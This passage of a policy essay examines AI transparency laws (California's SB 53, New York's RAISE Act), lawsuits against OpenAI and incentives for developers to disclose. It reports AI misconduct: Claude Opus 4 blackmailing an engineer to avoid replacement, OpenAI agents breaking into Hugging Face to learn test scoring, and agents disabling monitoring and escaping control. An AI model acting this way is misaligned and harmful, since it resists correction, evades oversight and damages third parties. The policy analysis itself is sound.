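The reports can also be very short. According to IRMI, a New York report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved a model in use inside the company.

### What the public doesn't get to see

Large developers must also send California summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally. These summaries could be the most valuable information the law collects, since employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have said that their companies' most dangerous models are unreleased. But developers submit the summaries confidentially, and the state's public records law doesn't require it to release incident reports, according to the text that Sidley reproduced. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

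There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model escaped from a test could help someone repeat the attack. The state can also act on confidential reports that voters never see. But these reports won't produce the kind of pressure that made polluters clean up, because investors and neighbors can't use them to compare companies.

SB 53 also leaves out many incidents that most people would call serious. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's agents didn't physically hurt anyone when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so a company could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report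 a similar attack.

The computing power threshold creates a problem like the one in Massachusetts. If a developer learns to train an equally capable model with less computing power, the model can fall outside the law without being any safer.

SB 53 also makes it an offense for a large developer to break the promises in its own framework. This makes the promises more believable, but it gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones, which they are less likely to break. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. There is no evidence that the law was the reason, and competitors' progress is a more obvious explanation.

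### Employees and auditors

Whistleblower protection makes hidden dangers more likely to come out, but California's new protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic and announced his resignation on X, would probably have met neither condition. An older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but building a dangerous model may not be illegal.

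Companies can also use contracts to discourage employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it and threatened to cancel the shares of those who refused. No law had stopped the practice, but OpenAI dropped it within days of a report in *Vox* that depended on leaked documents.

Outside auditors might find problems that no employee is willing to report. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire such auditors by the end of the month under a voluntary accord with the White House. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, so the auditors may have to begin before anyone has settled what they should check. Whether the public learns more will depend on whether the auditors may publish their findings.

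### Did developers reveal more before the laws took effect?

In three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about building, testing and distributing their models.

| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
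| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The average rose by 21 points in seven months and then fell by most of that amount. The researchers changed their criteria and the list of companies for the 2025 edition, so developers may not have become as secretive as the fall suggests. Public concern about AI was steady over this period. Competition is a more plausible cause of any real decline, because a developer that explains how it built a model helps its rivals.

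Some developers have published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said it didn't need one because the model was not at the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report by the time they release any new model the law covers, so delays like Google's and xAI's could lead to a fine. This is a modest but real gain, because a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using the model.

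Anthropic published damaging results that no law required it to disclose. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an invented scenario in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the engineer 84% of the time. Outsiders probably would not have discovered this, and it made headlines around the world. Anthropic kept publishing such tests afterward. This is strong evidence of candor, although the company may also have expected to gain a reputation for honesty.

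### What the companies asked lawmakers for

The gap between executives' public statements and what their companies want from lawmakers is often easier to document than the executives' private beliefs. Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, yet OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required extensive testing, a way to shut a model down, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

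OpenAI took a softer approach to SB 53. In August 2025, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code of practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill the next month.

*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul sought to scale back the act after the technology industry lobbied against it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes how the bill was weakened. The original required developers to adopt safety plans before releasing a model and to review them every year, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version still requires developers to publish their plans, but no longer before release.

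OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the law after Hochul signed it. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a political group that had promised to spend heavily against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors. Brockman gave the money personally, so it doesn't prove what the company wanted. Still, OpenAI's press statements alone would have given voters a poor idea of how hard people in the industry were fighting such laws.

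Anthropic has been more consistent, but its public statements and lobbying also differed in 2026. In June, Dario Amodei called for binding tests that would let the government block dangerous models. On October 16, *Politico* published a leaked confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

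Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The following month, Amodei wrote that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law. The leak may have pushed him toward this position or only made him state it more clearly. A draft bill is also an opening offer, which a company may weaken to attract reluctant legislators. Anthropic asked for less protection from AI's dangers in private than it had in public, though it didn't contradict its warnings about how serious they are.

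### How the July 2026 incidents came out

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21. OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening and says it learned of it days later from Hugging Face, so it couldn't have kept the attack secret for long.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, added a great deal when it published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring it. The difference matters for preventing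 another attack, because locking up the answers wouldn't stop an agent from looking for the scoring rules.

OpenAI published a longer account on August 26, acknowledging that its agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said someone had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but anyone who read only OpenAI's statement would have thought the incident was less serious than it was.

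In September, *The New York Times* and the BBC reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into other targets, including an Australian government website. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, revealed that OpenAI had told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua noted that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

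The missing incidents may have been less serious than the published ones. "Losing control" could cover anything from an agent that ignored an instruction to one that attacked a hospital, and OpenAI may have published the worst cases. But outsiders can't check this without a list. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, already public information, and redacted messages. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office.

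In the other July incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute says no harm resulted. Both the institute and Anthropic published detailed investigations in October. The institute had repeated the scenario and found the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

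A government tester was involved in this case from the start, so Anthropic was not the only source of information about its own model. The institute doesn't sell shares, and it ran an experiment that established whether the model had simply mistaken reality for a simulation, a question Anthropic might have preferred to leave open. Still, about three months passed between the test and these investigations. Although a newspaper could have published a story much sooner, it couldn't have rerun the test.

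### When a warning becomes evidence

American courts usually don't let people prove a fact by quoting what someone said outside the courtroom, unless the opposing side said it. Lawyers suing OpenAI can therefore quote an old interview with Altman, but OpenAI generally can't use its own press releases to prove that it was careful.

A developer's warning can help people suing the company in two ways. In a negligence case, they must usually show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm, and it helps if the developer had predicted it. Some laws also impose larger penalties on a company that knew or should have known its conduct was wrong. A specific warning is much better evidence than a general one. An executive's statement that AI might end humanity hardly proves that he expected a chatbot to give a teenager bad medical advice. A judge can also exclude a frightening quotation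 if it would prejudice a jury more than inform it.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. It also quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which said the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. Florida argues that these warnings show the company had known about the danger for years, yet it also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people.

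These accusations can be consistent. OpenAI could have warned specialists while leaving its customers uninformed, since few parents read a technical report before letting a child use ChatGPT. A developer that wants its warnings to count in its favor legally has to put them next to the product, where users will see them and where they hurt sales most. Florida is also suing Altman personally, so an executive deciding how frankly to speak may worry about his own money as well as his company's.

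Bonta cites OpenAI's warnings to argue that it knew of the danger, and its assurances to argue that it misled people. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while repeatedly telling the public that it had suitable safeguards.

| What a developer does | How an opponent may use it in court |
|---|---|
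| Warns of a danger | To show that the developer foresaw the harm |
| Says its safeguards work | To show deception, if they didn't |
| Says nothing | To show that it failed to warn |
| Publishes an account of an incident | To show what went wrong and how long it had been going on |

Developers face some legal risk whether they speak or stay silent, so lawsuits don't simply encourage silence. The risk is greatest for a developer that issues prominent warnings about a problem and then assures the public that it is under control, as several AI companies have done.

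The possible penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court would count violations. Xinhua reports that California wants each of two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations, one for every loss of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one for each of a million people who had relied on a misleading assurance, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he considers illegal, which could cost it far more than the fines.

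### How the states used OpenAI's own words

OpenAI's frank statements appeared in legal documents within weeks. On August 4, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack. They quoted OpenAI's description of an unreleased model as "even more capable" and its account of which safeguards it had left out of the test, then promised "decisive action" (State attorneys general, 2026). They also directed the company to keep everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presented the letter as a demand for transparency, but a company lawyer who read it might well have advised saying less.

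In October, Altman told *Politico* that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's freedom to use it. He was candid about a tradeoff that every maker of cars or medicines faces. Ten days later, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, read the remark aloud while announcing a lawsuit against his company and said, "We refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

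Seven other states sued OpenAI the same day: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately. Some of them also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that such AI is aligned with human values. OpenAI's chief scientist had publicly warned about self-improving AI five weeks earlier.

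One company's disclosures can also create legal trouble for its competitors. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with OpenAI's escaped agents and goes on to incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The lawsuit gives all five companies a reason to care how much the others admit.

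The Federal Trade Commission has also been investigating. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might more easily pursue a company for making a false claim about safeguards than for saying nothing about them. It generally keeps what it collects in an investigation confidential, so, like California's emergency office, it could learn a lot that the public doesn't.

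### Did the threat of lawsuits silence OpenAI?

OpenAI kept publishing after the legal threats began. It released its August report three weeks after the letter from the 15 attorneys general. California served the company with a subpoena on September 30, and within days, according to Boone, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta then cited both publications in his lawsuit.

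This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory that lawsuits silence companies. But we don't know what OpenAI would have published without the threat of a lawsuit, and its lawyers may have removed a great deal. The company also had other people to convince, including customers who needed to know whether their own systems were safe. The suit may have its main effect later, now that OpenAI has seen a court filing that relies partly on its own research.

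Without Bonta's subpoenas, the public might never have learned of the 80 losses of control. If the case goes to trial, his lawyers could obtain internal emails that reveal what executives believed, as lawsuits against cigarette makers did. Lawsuits make it riskier for developers to admit a problem, but they also increase the chance that a cover-up will be exposed and the penalty if it is.

Lawmakers can limit the legal consequences of an admission without eliminating liability altogether. American courts usually don't allow people to prove negligence by pointing out that a company fixed a problem afterward, because otherwise companies might hesitate to fix things. Federal law goes further for aviation by barring people who sue over a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, though they can still use the underlying facts. Pilots who promptly report their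 own unintentional mistakes to a confidential program run by NASA can often avoid a penalty.

New York has taken a small step in this direction. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) explains that a developer reporting an incident can qualify its liability by distinguishing what it controlled from what others controlled. That could encourage companies to report sooner, but it also invites them to fill the report with excuses. Full immunity would be worse, since a reckless developer could escape responsibility just by reporting the incident.

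### What investors are entitled to know

A company that sells shares also risks being sued by investors over what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the main federal rule against securities fraud, but half-truths do. Under the stricter law on public share offerings, a company can be liable if its prospectus omits a required important fact, even if nobody intended to deceive.

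A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as something that might happen. Facebook told its investors that other companies could misuse people's data, though it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, already had. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that shareholders could sue over this, and the Supreme Court later left the ruling in place. An AI developer would take a similar risk if it wrote that its models "may" escape from a test when some already have.

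If the shares in Anthropic's $81 billion sale lost 10% of their value because the prospectus had hidden something important, buyers could claim about $8 billion, roughly 8,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, California's transparency law. Investor law therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to disclose risks than SB 53 does.

Disclosures to investors aren't always informative. A cautious lawyer lists every possible danger, from lawsuits to the end of civilization, so that nobody can later complain that one was left out. An investor then learns that a model might deceive its makers, but not that it did so in 12% of tests. Investor law also protects people from losing money rather than from AI, so a flaw that endangered strangers but was unlikely to affect profits might not count as important enough to include. OpenAI, which decided not to go public in 2026,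 doesn't have to publish a prospectus yet.
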